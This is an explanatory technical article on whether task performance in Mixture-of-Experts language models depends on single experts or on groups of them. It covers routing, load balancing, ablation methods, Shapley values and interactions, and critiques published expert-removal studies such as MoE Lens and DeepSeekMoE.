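# Single experts or groups of experts: what task performance depends on in Mixture-of-Experts models

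## What a Mixture-of-Experts model is and what is in dispute

A Mixture-of-Experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any one input. Many of the large language models released since 2024 use this design. Its advantage is that developers can add parameters (the values learned in training) while keeping the computation per word roughly constant, whereas in an ordinary network the two rise together.

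It is an open question whether the experts in a trained Mixture-of-Experts model are specialists, as the name might suggest, with one for chemistry and another for French verbs. The answer matters in practice. If a single expert handled arithmetic, a researcher could study that expert, repair it or remove it. If arithmetic depends on many experts acting together, describing each one separately may explain little.

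### How one layer works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, so a later layer works on the sum of everything before it.

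A Mixture-of-Experts layer has a set of experts in place of the single feed-forward network. Each expert is itself a feed-forward network, and beside them sits a small network called the router. Call the token's vector *u* at the point where it reaches the experts. The router compares *u* with one stored vector per expert, which yields a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The *k* experts with the highest scores then run, and the others do nothing for this token in this layer. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. The vector *h* that leaves the layer is

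$$h = u + \sum_{j \in S} F_j(u) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

where *S* is the set of shared experts with outputs *F*, *T* is the set of *k* active experts with outputs *E*, and *g* is the routing weight, the number that multiplies an active expert's output before the layer adds it in.

In a layer with four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* = 2, softmax gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer then adds 0.64 times the output of the top expert and 0.24 times the output of the second. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) defines routing weights this way. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to the chosen experts only, which makes the two weights 0.73 and 0.27. The difference matters when a researcher removes experts, because if the weights must sum to one, removing one expert can increase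 the weights of the others.

Shared experts came into wide use through DeepSeekMoE, a design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Earlier models typically had 8 or 16 large experts per layer, and Dai and colleagues saw two problems with this. With so few experts, each one receives tokens on very different subjects and has to store unrelated knowledge together. Several experts also end up storing the same things, because tokens of every sort need some common knowledge. To reduce the mixing, DeepSeekMoE splits each expert into smaller ones and runs proportionately more of them. It also sets some experts aside as shared to hold the common knowledge, so that the routed experts are free to specialize. The stated aim was for each expert to acquire "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". A later section covers Dai and colleagues' removal experiments, which bear on how far the model achieved this.

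### Sizes, and the number of possible teams

Three open models recur in the experiments. OLMoE-1B-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite follows the DeepSeekMoE design, which includes shared experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba, has more experts per layer and no shared experts.

All three are small by current standards. Mistral AI's page for its largest model, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 52 billion are active. According to the model card, as reported in news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts, of which four run at each step together with one shared expert.

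| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active | Shared | Possible teams in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 4,426,165,368 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 74,974,368 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1,429,702,652,400 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 128 | 4 | 1 | 10,668,000 |

The last column gives the number of sets of routed experts that the router could pick for a token. Dai and colleagues use this number to argue for small experts. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible sets. If each expert is split into four and the layer picks 8 of the resulting 64, the computation stays the same but the number of possible sets exceeds 4.4 billion.

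The number of possible combinations makes it hard to find out which experts a task depends on. A researcher can remove the 64 experts of an OLMoE layer one at a time in an afternoon, but cannot test every group of eight. Each of the 16 layers also selects its eight experts separately, so one token passes through 128 of the model's 1,024 experts. "One expert" can therefore mean one expert in the whole model or one in each layer.

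### Cooperation and competition in the original design

The idea is older than language models. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, were looking for a way around interference, the tendency of a single network trained on several subtasks to learn slowly and generalize badly because progress on one subtask disturbs the others. They proposed several expert networks and a gating network, the ancestor of the router, that decides which expert handles which case. Their discussion turns on how to measure the system's error during training, and they compare two formulas. Let *d* be the desired output, *o* the output of an expert, and *p* the share that the gating network gives to that expert. The first formula measures the error of the blended output:

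$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\,o_i \Big\|^2$$

The alternative measures each expert's own error and averages the results:

$$E_{\text{own}} = \sum_i p_i\,\| d - o_i \|^2$$

For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal shares output 6 and 14. Their blended output is 10, so the blended error is zero and training leaves both experts unchanged. The other formula averages the experts' individual squared errors. Each expert is off by 4, so the average is 16 and training pushes both towards 10.

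With the blended error, each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others. A change in one expert changes that error, and so changes how all the others should adjust. Jacobs and colleagues observed that this coupling makes the experts "cooperate nicely" but tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case. With the own-error formula, every expert has to produce the entire answer. An expert's share of a case grows if it does better than the weighted average and shrinks if it does worse, so the system tends to give each case to a single expert.

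They tested the competitive version on recordings of 75 speakers, where the task was to tell four vowels apart by two resonant frequencies of the voice. The simulations used a third formula, also competitive, which trains the best-fitting expert faster in the early stages. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All reached 90 per cent accuracy on new speakers. In every run, only two or three experts were still in use at the end. In the run that they plot in detail, one expert ended up separating one pair of vowels, while two others each handled part of the slightly curved boundary between the other pair. One subtask was therefore split between two experts even though the design favours using a single expert.

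The Mixture-of-Experts layer in a present-day language model is of the blended kind, adding up the weighted outputs of its active experts. Training scores only the model's final prediction, and no term in that score measures whether an expert's output would be useful alone. One difference from the 1991 setup is that an expert receives no correction from a token it does not run on, so the coupling within a layer holds only among experts that run together. A layer with one active expert and no shared experts would not have this coupling, but it would still be coupled to other layers, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

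This gives some reason to expect experts to work together, but does not establish that they do. One expert in a blend can still have a routing weight of 0.9 and an output that determines the answer.

### Load balancing

If nothing prevents it, a router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. The experts it picks early receive more training, become more useful and are then picked more often, while the rest stay nearly untrained. Engineers call this routing collapse. They usually prevent it with load balancing, a penalty during training that grows when the work is uneven.

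Dai and colleagues compute their load-balancing penalty from the fraction of tokens that select each routed expert, scaled so that an even share counts as 1, and the average softmax score the router gives that expert. They multiply these two quantities for each expert, add up the products, and multiply the sum by a small constant. With 64 routed experts and 8 active, even routing makes the sum equal to 1. If every token went to the same eight experts and the router gave the others scores near zero, the sum would approach 8. Training therefore lowers the scores of overused experts. A related penalty evens out the load between the processors that hold the experts. They give that penalty a larger constant and keep the one for individual experts small, because strict balance between experts harms the model's performance.

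Balanced routing makes it unlikely that any expert handles only one narrow subject. In an OLMoE layer with even routing, each expert runs on one in eight tokens. Arithmetic makes up far less than an eighth of ordinary training text, so an expert that ran only on arithmetic would fall well short of its share, and the balancing penalty would steer other tokens towards it. Arithmetic could still depend on one expert that also does many other things, because balance applies to the average over large amounts of text and doesn't limit how a particular subject is distributed. A perfectly balanced layer could send all arithmetic to the same eight experts.

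### The two positions as testable claims

One position is that a given task has a dominant expert. If so, removing that expert should make the model fail at the task but leave other tasks largely intact, and removing any other expert that processes a similar share of the tokens should not make the task fail. A stronger version is that the dominant expert is also sufficient, meaning that the model can still perform the task without the other routed experts.

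The other position is that performance depends on a group of experts. This can be true in two ways, which lead to opposite results in the simplest experiment, removing one expert. The experts may be redundant, so that any of several can do the work and removing one barely affects performance. Or the task may need several experts together, in which case removing any one of them seriously harms performance.

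| If the task depends on | Remove one of the experts involved | Remove all of them | Keep one of them, remove the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant expert | Task fails | Same experiment | Task works |
| A group with redundancy | Little change | Task fails | Task largely works |
| A group with joint need | Task fails | Task fails | Task fails |

A trained model will probably show a mixture of these pure cases, but the table explains why no single result decides the matter. If a task fails when one expert is removed, that expert may be dominant, or it may belong to a team in which removing any other member would also make the task fail. If nothing changes, the expert may have no role in the task, or it may have a good substitute.

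### The 2024 dispute over what routing follows

Before removing experts, many researchers used an easier method: they ran different kinds of text through the model and counted which experts the router selected. In 2024, such counts led to a disagreement that still affects how people talk about experts.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, described a model with 8 experts per layer, 2 of them active, and looked for experts that specialised in particular subjects. They found that tokens were distributed across experts very similarly for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, and slightly differently for synthetic mathematics problems. The patterns they did see looked syntactic. For example, indentation in computer code tended to go to the same experts. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, reported that routing depended mostly on the identity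 of the token and little on context, and that these assignments settled early in training.

Later that year, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) reported in *OLMoE* results closer to the popular picture of experts that specialize by subject. Some experts in their model ran much more often than chance on scientific papers or on code. When they applied the same count to Mixtral, they found much smaller differences between subjects. They also found experts that favored particular vocabulary.

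Part of the disagreement therefore came from differences between models. Another part comes from how specialization is measured, because the effects of topic and token identity are hard to separate. Code and philosophy have different vocabularies, so a router that used only the token's identity would still send the two kinds of text to different experts. Counting expert use by subject would make this look like specialization in subjects. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing how the same token is routed in different contexts.

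Even a clear answer would not settle what task performance depends on, because selection counts measure how often an expert runs, not what its output does. Performance may not depend on a frequently selected expert if its routing weight is small, if what it adds to the residual stream has no bearing on the answer, or if another expert would have supplied the same thing in its absence. Conversely, an expert that runs equally often on every subject may still be necessary for arithmetic.

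There is also a theoretical reason not to equate the inputs routed to an expert with what the expert itself computes. He and colleagues consider experts that each output one fixed number whatever the input. Averaging these experts with fixed weights gives another fixed number. But if the router chooses and weights them according to the input, a layer with enough experts can approximate any continuous function within a given range, even when only *k* of them run at a time. For a function of one variable between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, the best fixed number can be wrong by as much as 0.5. With 64 constant experts and 8 active, they prove that some setting of the layer keeps the error to at most 0.0625. Every expert in such a layer could be selected for a sharply defined set of inputs and look like a perfect specialist in a count of selections, even though the routing and combination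 produce the function and the experts compute nothing.

Experts in language models compute far more than constants, so the proof does not describe OLMoE or Qwen3. It does show that knowing an expert runs on mathematical text is not enough to conclude that it does the mathematics. To support that conclusion, a researcher has to change which experts run and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

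## What removing experts can and cannot show

Ablation means removing or silencing part of a model and measuring how its performance changes. Quite different arrangements among the experts can produce the same result. The result also depends on how the researcher removes the expert and what they measure afterwards.

### Four ways for two experts to share a task

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's performance on a task when only the experts in the set *S* are present and everything else in the model stays as it was. The effect of removing expert *i* alone is

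$$d_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } i)$$

and the interaction between experts *i* and *j* is

$$I_{ij} = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{without } i) - v(\text{without } j) + v(\text{without both})$$

The interaction between two experts equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, minus the effect of removing both. It is negative when removing both lowers performance more than the two separate removals combined, and positive when it lowers performance less. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on measuring interactions in machine learning, uses the same signs, with positive for synergy, negative for redundancy and zero for independent contributions.

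Suppose a model has just two experts, A and B, and scores 1 on a task with both present and 0 with both removed.

| How the task depends on A and B | Score with A only | Score with B only | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Interaction | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is dominant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
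| Joint need | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Additive shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With redundancy, removing either expert alone has no effect, although the task depends entirely on the pair. With joint need, the two single-removal effects add up to 2, twice the score the model could lose, so a single-removal effect does not measure an expert's share of the work. The interaction alone does not distinguish all the cases either, because it is zero both when A is dominant and when the two experts contribute independently.

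Removing experts in pairs can still miss experts that a task depends on. If three experts are interchangeable, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pair interaction is zero, but the task fails when all three are removed. Testing every combination would also take many runs, because an OLMoE layer has 2,016 pairs of experts and 41,664 triples, and the whole model has 523,776 pairs.

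The last column of the table gives each expert's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Experts are added one at a time, starting from none, and an expert's Shapley value is the rise in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. With redundancy, the first expert added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. With joint need, the score rises only when the second expert is added, so each again gets 0.5. The Shapley value therefore detects redundant experts that single removals miss, but it is the same for redundancy, joint need and additive shares.

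A researcher can also start with both experts removed and restore one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes joint need as an AND gate, redundancy as an OR gate and additive shares as an ADDER gate. It proves that disturbing parts of a working model fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while restoring parts of a disturbed model fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. The paper concerns connections inside language models in general, not experts, but the table shows the same pattern, in that removing one expert reveals joint need and restoring one reveals redundancy.

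The word "redundancy" is also used in another sense. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on cell biology, cites a companion experiment on 20 pairs of internal features. Removing both features always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, and the paper calls this redundancy. The interaction is positive by the formula above, as it is in joint need, because removing one feature had already caused part of the damage that removing the other would cause.

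### Three ways to remove an expert

In the earlier example of a layer with four experts and router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top two experts run. If their weights must sum to one, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. There are three common ways to remove the top expert, two of which mask it, or hide it from the router.

| What the researcher does | Weight of second expert | Weight of third expert | Question this answers |
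|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact layer) | 0.27 | 0 | |
| Sets the top expert's output to zero | 0.27 | 0 | What does its output contribute while the rest of the layer stays the same? |
| Masks it and rescales the remaining weights | 1.00 | 0 | Can the other chosen experts do the work if they take over its share? |
| Masks it and lets the next-ranked expert run | 0.73 | 0.27 | How well does the model work without this expert for good? |

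Setting the expert's output to zero changes the least, but the layer may then add a smaller vector to the residual stream than later layers ever received in training. Some of the damage can come from that mismatch rather than from losing what the expert computed. Rescaling restores the weights' usual total, but here it nearly quadruples the second expert's weight, and too much of that expert's output may also hurt performance.

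Letting the next-ranked expert run in place of the removed one most closely resembles pruning, which permanently removes experts to save memory. If this has little effect, the model has a replacement, which may be an expert that did nothing for this token in the intact model. The same expert can therefore look necessary when a researcher zeroes its output and dispensable when another expert replaces it, so two studies that disagree about an expert may both be correct.

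Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, split the error from this last method into two parts. With *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ for the outputs of the top three experts, the split in the example is

$$\underbrace{(0.73\,E_1 - 0.27\,E_3)}_{\text{substitution}} + \underbrace{(0.27 - 0.73)\,E_2}_{\text{renormalization}}$$

The substitution part comes from replacing one expert with another, and the renormalization part comes from the change in the remaining expert's weight. Tseng and colleagues argue that the renormalization part is usually small, because pruning tends to remove experts with low weights and their replacements only narrowly missed selection. This reasoning does not apply to an experiment that removes an expert because it seems important. In the example, the second expert's weight changes by 0.46.

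### Tokens, layers and measures

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, set the output of one active expert to zero for one token in one layer, which is about the smallest removal possible, and recorded the change in loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, measured in nats. With this method they could remove up to seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE's early and middle layers with little change in the average loss, as a later section details.

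Removing an expert at one token leaves it active at all earlier tokens, and attention can still carry forward what it contributed there. Removing the expert at every token prevents this, but it also disrupts everything else the expert does, and in a long answer an early mistake can cause errors in later steps.

Researchers also have to choose whether to remove experts from one layer or from all of them. If they remove an expert from one layer, later layers may make up for the loss, so a small effect doesn't establish that the expert contributed nothing. Removing experts from all layers makes this less likely, but the result then concerns a group. Each layer has its own router and experts, so the fifth expert in one layer has no special connection with the fifth expert in the next.

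A claim that two experts are redundant or need each other applies only to the measure used, because another measure can lead to a different conclusion from the same model behavior. Suppose that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, that removing either A or B halves this to 0.4, and that removing both leaves 0.2. Measured by loss, each single removal adds 0.69 nats and the joint removal adds twice that, so the interaction is zero. Measured by probability, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2, or +0.2, which suggests that the experts need each other. Now suppose that the researcher only counts whether the right answer is the most probable one, and that another answer overtakes it only when both experts are missing. The single removals then have no effect, the joint removal lowers the score from 1 to 0, and the interaction is −1, the value for full redundancy.

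All these removals treat the expert as a single unit, so they can show whether an expert matters but not how many of its internal channels do. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that in some experts nearly 40 per cent of the channels carry negligible information. Where removing all of an expert's channels noticeably raised the loss, restoring a small fraction of them could recover much of the performance.

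### The controls that a claim needs

Removing parts of a model usually makes it worse, so to conclude that particular experts matter for arithmetic, a researcher has to show that removing them does more harm than removing others. The simplest comparison is with the same number of experts picked at random from the same layers. The layers have to match because damage at different depths can have very different effects. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss) from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three from the last layer raised it to 8.71. Because this comparison is between different layers, it cannot by itself rule out that removing any three early experts would have had the same effect.

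Random experts are an unfair comparison if the suspected expert runs unusually often. Removing an expert that runs on 30 per cent of tokens disturbs ten times as many tokens as removing one that runs on 3 per cent. The comparison experts should therefore run about as often as the suspected expert on the task's text. Otherwise, the ablation may show little more than how often the router selects each expert.

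To tell whether the damage is confined to arithmetic, the researcher also has to test the altered model on unrelated tasks, which should be about as easily disrupted as arithmetic. The same damage can make a model fail word problems that take ten correct steps but barely lower its score on a two-way multiple-choice test, where guessing alone scores 50 per cent. Comparing only those two tasks would make a general weakening of the model look like a loss of mathematical ability.

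Searching many experts also produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests all 1,024 experts in OLMoE at a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 51 will pass by chance even if none matters. Engmann and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests for each model. They also checked that the removal worked as intended. Removing an expert had to change the loss more at a token where it was active than at one where it was inactive, and undoing the removal had to restore the original loss.

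### Necessary, sufficient and specific

An expert is necessary for a task if the task fails without it, and sufficient if the task still works when the other experts are removed. In the two-expert example, a dominant expert is both. Redundant experts are each sufficient but not necessary, and experts with joint need are each necessary but not sufficient. With additive shares, neither expert is fully necessary or fully sufficient. Testing both properties therefore distinguishes all four arrangements, which neither the interaction nor the Shapley values can do alone.

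Whether an expert is necessary or sufficient depends on what else is present. An expert may be sufficient within its layer, meaning the model keeps working without the other experts in that layer, while still relying on hundreds of experts in other layers. An expert may also be necessary only because the researcher has already removed its substitute. Since a trained model rarely goes from full performance to none, the size of the drop is more informative than the label "necessary" or "sufficient".

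An expert can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. An expert is specific to arithmetic if removing it harms arithmetic much more than other tasks. An expert that supplies something required for every prediction would be necessary for arithmetic, but also for French and chemistry. The dominant-expert position requires an expert to be both necessary and specific.

### Shapley values and interactions in real models

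Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts in the 32 layers of Mixtral 8x7B. They sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts because trying every one is impossible, and the calculation still took almost nine days on one processor. They scored the model on adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities.

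One expert in the second layer dominated its layer on every kind of task. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the layer's other seven experts together had no significant effect. This expert is therefore close to sufficient within its layer, but it is not strictly necessary, since the model keeps most of its accuracy without it. It is also not specific to any of the subjects.

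From the seventh layer on, however, the experts that contributed to one arithmetic task tended to contribute to the others too, while the overlap between arithmetic, language and capital cities was much smaller. This supports the idea that groups of experts, rather than single experts, specialize by subject to some extent.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the ranking from the arithmetic tasks on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which the model scored about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, and removing a single high-ranking expert lowered it by about as much. Without the top 40, accuracy fell to zero. The ranking is clearly informative, even on problems that were not used to produce it. But Dixit and colleagues compared only the top and bottom of the ranking. They did not remove a random group of 40 experts or test an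 unrelated task, so the model may need some of the top 40 for everything. They also note that individual contributions cannot show whether two experts overlap. In addition, in a random order of 256 experts, half the steps take place with more than half of the experts missing, when the model is very different from the one people use.

Other work uses Shapley values to decide which experts to prune. *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by random sampling, as Dixit and colleagues do. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) avoids repeated removals by defining the value of a set of experts as the number of times the router picks exactly that set. Its scores describe routing rather than performance, so an expert whose output was always zero could still get a high score.

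Two pruning studies from 2026 examine pairs of experts. For each pair that runs on the same token, Tseng and colleagues multiply the sizes of the two weighted outputs and average the products. They then prune the set of experts with the smallest total of these pair terms and the corresponding terms for single experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 routed experts per layer, the pair terms were on average 33 per cent as large as the single-expert terms. Without the pair terms, the method makes the same choices as REAP, an established method that scores each expert separately, so any difference in performance between the two methods comes from the pair terms.

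In a comparison of five pruning methods on three models, the version with pair terms beat REAP every time on a benchmark of software engineering tasks when 40 to 50 per cent of the experts were removed. The average advantage was 2.8 per cent, and it was smaller on simple factual recall. This is good evidence that scoring experts one by one loses useful information. It does not show how the experts interact, because the pair term is a product of two output sizes and can never be negative. Two experts with identical outputs get the same pair term as two experts whose outputs are equally large but complement each other.

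Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Meets Synergy*, do try to separate the two kinds. They give each expert *i* a dial *m*, set to 1 when the expert is present and 0 when it is absent, and estimate how the loss *L* bends as two dials move together:

$$H_{ij} \approx \text{average over the data of } \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_j}$$

They treat a positive value as redundancy and a negative value as synergy. These signs are the reverse of those used above, because *H* describes a loss, where higher is worse. The estimate can wrongly indicate redundancy when the experts' contributions are simply additive. If two experts each lower the loss by 0.5 independently of one another, both slopes are −0.5 and their product is +0.25, although the true interaction is zero.

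On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the experts that Lin and colleagues selected in this way reached an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent over four benchmarks, against 72.3 per cent for REAP and 64.2 per cent for random selection. All these figures were measured after fine-tuning, a further round of training in which the remaining experts and the router can adapt to the loss of the removed experts. They therefore show how well a reduced model can relearn the tasks, not how the experts divided the work in the original model.

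## DeepSeekMoE: one expert standing in for six

In *MoE Lens: An Expert Is All You Need*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) make the boldest case for a single expert. They study a DeepSeekMoE model with two shared experts and 64 routed experts per layer, with six of the routed experts active for each token. They claim that the expert with the highest routing weight for a token supplies most of what the six supply together. The claim dates from 2025, when the abstract of Chaudhari's workshop version gave the same headline figures.

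As part of their evidence, Chaudhari and colleagues computed, for each subject, the share of tokens for which each expert was among the six active ones. If routing were even, every expert would be active for 6/64 of tokens, or 9.4 per cent. On any one subject, a few experts ran far more often than that, and most showed little preference. The abstract describes this as very few experts handling over 50 per cent of routing decisions, which is easy to misread. Each token has six places to fill, so the shares of all 64 experts add up to 600 per cent. An expert that runs on half the tokens fills only one place in twelve, and it would take six such experts to fill half the places. Like the routing counts of 2024, these shares do not show what the experts' outputs do, which the rest of the paper examines.

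### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

A language model makes its prediction in one last step. It normalizes the residual stream after the final layer and multiplies it by a matrix, *W*, that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens, a technique from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies this last step early, to the vector *h* at some intermediate layer:

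$$\text{prediction at an intermediate layer} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h)\,W\big)$$

The result is roughly the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Applying the lens at successive layers shows how the prediction develops.

Chaudhari and colleagues used it to compare two vectors in each layer. With *u* for the residual stream just before the experts, and the active experts in order of routing weight, these are

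$$H_1 = u + g_1E_1(u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_6 = u + \sum_{i=1}^{6} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

Through the lens, *H*₁ and the layer's full output gave nearly identical probabilities for the next token and mostly decoded to the same token. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was high in all 27 expert layers and reached 0.95 in some. When the model ran one routed expert per layer instead of six, perplexity rose by only 5 per cent on English, French and code.

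### What a cosine of 0.95 is worth

Both vectors contain *u*, and this alone could produce most of the agreement. Suppose that *u* has length 10 and that two experts produce updates *a* and *b*, each of length 2, at right angles to *u* and to each other. The updates share nothing, and their cosine is 0. Adding *u* to both gives

$$\frac{(u+a)\cdot(u+b)}{\|u+a\|\,\|u+b\|} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{104}\,\sqrt{104}} = \frac{100}{104} \approx 0.96$$

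Two unrelated updates would therefore score slightly higher than DeepSeekMoE's best figure. Leaving out one update scores even higher, because the cosine between *u* and *u* + *b* is 0.98.

In the real comparison the updates do overlap, since the top expert is one of the six. Suppose the top expert again adds a vector of length 2, and the other five together add a vector of length 3.35 at right angles to it and to *u*. The cosine between *H*₁ and *H*₆ is 0.95, even though the other five add more than the top expert does. Without *u*, the cosine between the two updates is 0.51. With no routed expert, *u* alone has a cosine of 0.93 with *H*₆.

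The right angles between experts are realistic. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran every expert in each layer of a DeepSeekMoE model of the same size, including those the router had not chosen, and compared their outputs on a short phrase. Most cosines were around zero, except in the last layer, where they were much larger. Lo and colleagues did not measure the angle between the outputs and the residual stream, so the lengths and angles above remain an illustration. But they also observed that the router often gave the top expert a much higher score than the other candidates, which favors the single-expert view.

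The logit lens has the same weakness as the cosine. If earlier layers have already made one next token much more likely than the others, the lens will usually decode that token from *u*, whatever the experts add. Chaudhari and colleagues do not list *u* alone among the states they decoded. Direct logit attribution (explained in a later section) avoids this problem by decoding only what one component adds.

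*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) has a better-controlled comparison, although it asks a different question. Engineers sometimes merge the weights of several models into one, and the merged model's router then picks different experts for some tokens. For 727 such changes, the researchers passed the same vector through the old and new sets of experts and compared the weighted sums, leaving out the residual stream. Even the best-matching pair of entering and leaving experts had an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the setting, yet the sums had average cosines of 0.90 to 0.98.

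They then drew random sets with the same overlap and the same routing weights, which scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower, between 0.75 and 0.86. So a large part of the similarity came from the experts and weights the two sets shared, and a smaller part from the router's choice of replacements. A powerful top expert in both sets could explain some of the part due to shared experts and weights. The rest looks like a property of the group, because no incoming expert resembled the one it replaced.

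### One routed expert, but never none

The perplexity result is stronger evidence than the cosine, because it comes from changing which experts run and measuring the model's predictions. The size of the effect is less certain. The abstract reports a 5 per cent rise in perplexity, but the plot shows "normalized log perplexity", which is a rescaled loss. A 5 per cent rise in perplexity is about 0.05 nats of loss. If the loss rose by 5 per cent, for example from 2 nats to 2.1, perplexity would be 10.5 per cent higher. Either increase would be modest for dropping five experts out of six.

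Chaudhari and colleagues do not report a run with no routed experts. When one routed expert runs in each layer, attention and the two shared experts still process every token. If removing all the routed experts raised perplexity by 6 per cent, their total contribution would be small, and the top expert would account for only about a sixth of it. If perplexity tripled, their contribution would be large, and the top expert would account for nearly all of it. The published figure is compatible with both results. The paper also does not report a run with a random expert in place of the top one.

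*Towards Efficient Mixture of Experts* (2024), a study of compression that covers Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, comes closest to testing a model without experts. One of its methods, Layer Drop, deletes entire expert layers, and the models kept performance comparable to the originals. Evidently some layers can lose all their experts without much harm, which makes it less surprising that a layer can lose five of six. But Layer Drop leaves the remaining layers intact, so it doesn't show how a model performs without any experts.

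Even with that control, the result would concern one expert per layer for each token, and the top expert changes from token to token. With one routed expert per layer, a token passes through 27 of them instead of 162, and the next token may use 27 others. Over a page of French, the model could still use most of its 1,728 routed experts. The experiment therefore has little bearing on whether French or arithmetic has a dominant expert.

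### The designers' own removals

In 2024 Dai and colleagues had run the opposite test, removing the top experts and keeping the rest. They used a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, in which one shared expert and seven of 63 routed experts run on each token. For each token they excluded a given proportion of the highest-scoring experts, and the router picked seven from those that remained. They did the same to a model of an older design, GShard, which has 16 large experts, two of them active and none shared. They used a GShard model with experts 50 per cent larger than standard so that both models started with the same loss, 1.808, on the Pile, a large collection of varied text.

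DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster than GShard's as the hidden proportion grew. Dai and colleagues plot the increase but give no further values. They conclude that DeepSeekMoE has less redundancy, since its lower-ranked experts are worse at replacing the top ones. The comparison seems fair in one respect, because hiding one expert in sixteen removes one of GShard's two active experts and about four of DeepSeekMoE's seven. DeepSeekMoE also keeps its shared expert throughout, which should limit the increase in loss. However, some of the increase may occur because neither model rescales the weights, so replacements enter with lower weights than the experts they replace. This may affect one design more than the other.

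In another test, Dai and colleagues removed the shared expert and ran an eighth routed expert instead, which kept computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83 per cent rise in perplexity. They infer that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack. However, the layer adds the shared expert's output at full strength, while it multiplies the eighth routed expert's output by a softmax score. That score is at most one eighth, because seven other scores are at least as large and all the scores sum to one. The higher loss could therefore reflect the layer's smaller output as well as missing knowledge.

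It also reflects what this model came to depend on during training. Dai and colleagues trained other models from scratch with two or four shared experts instead of one, and the loss stayed between 1.806 and 1.811. The standard GShard model, which has no shared expert, reached 1.867. Training a model without a shared expert can therefore raise the loss far less than removing the shared expert from a trained DeepSeekMoE.

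In a third test, Dai and colleagues lowered the number of active routed experts from seven to as few as three. With four, the loss was about the same as standard GShard's 1.867, so dropping the three lowest-ranked experts raised the loss by roughly 0.06 nats, or perplexity by 6 per cent. Chaudhari and colleagues report a similar increase from dropping five of six. The models and texts differ too much for a direct comparison, but in the smaller model, at least, the lower-ranked experts were useful. Dai and colleagues also trained a new model with only three active routed experts, and it still outperformed GShard.

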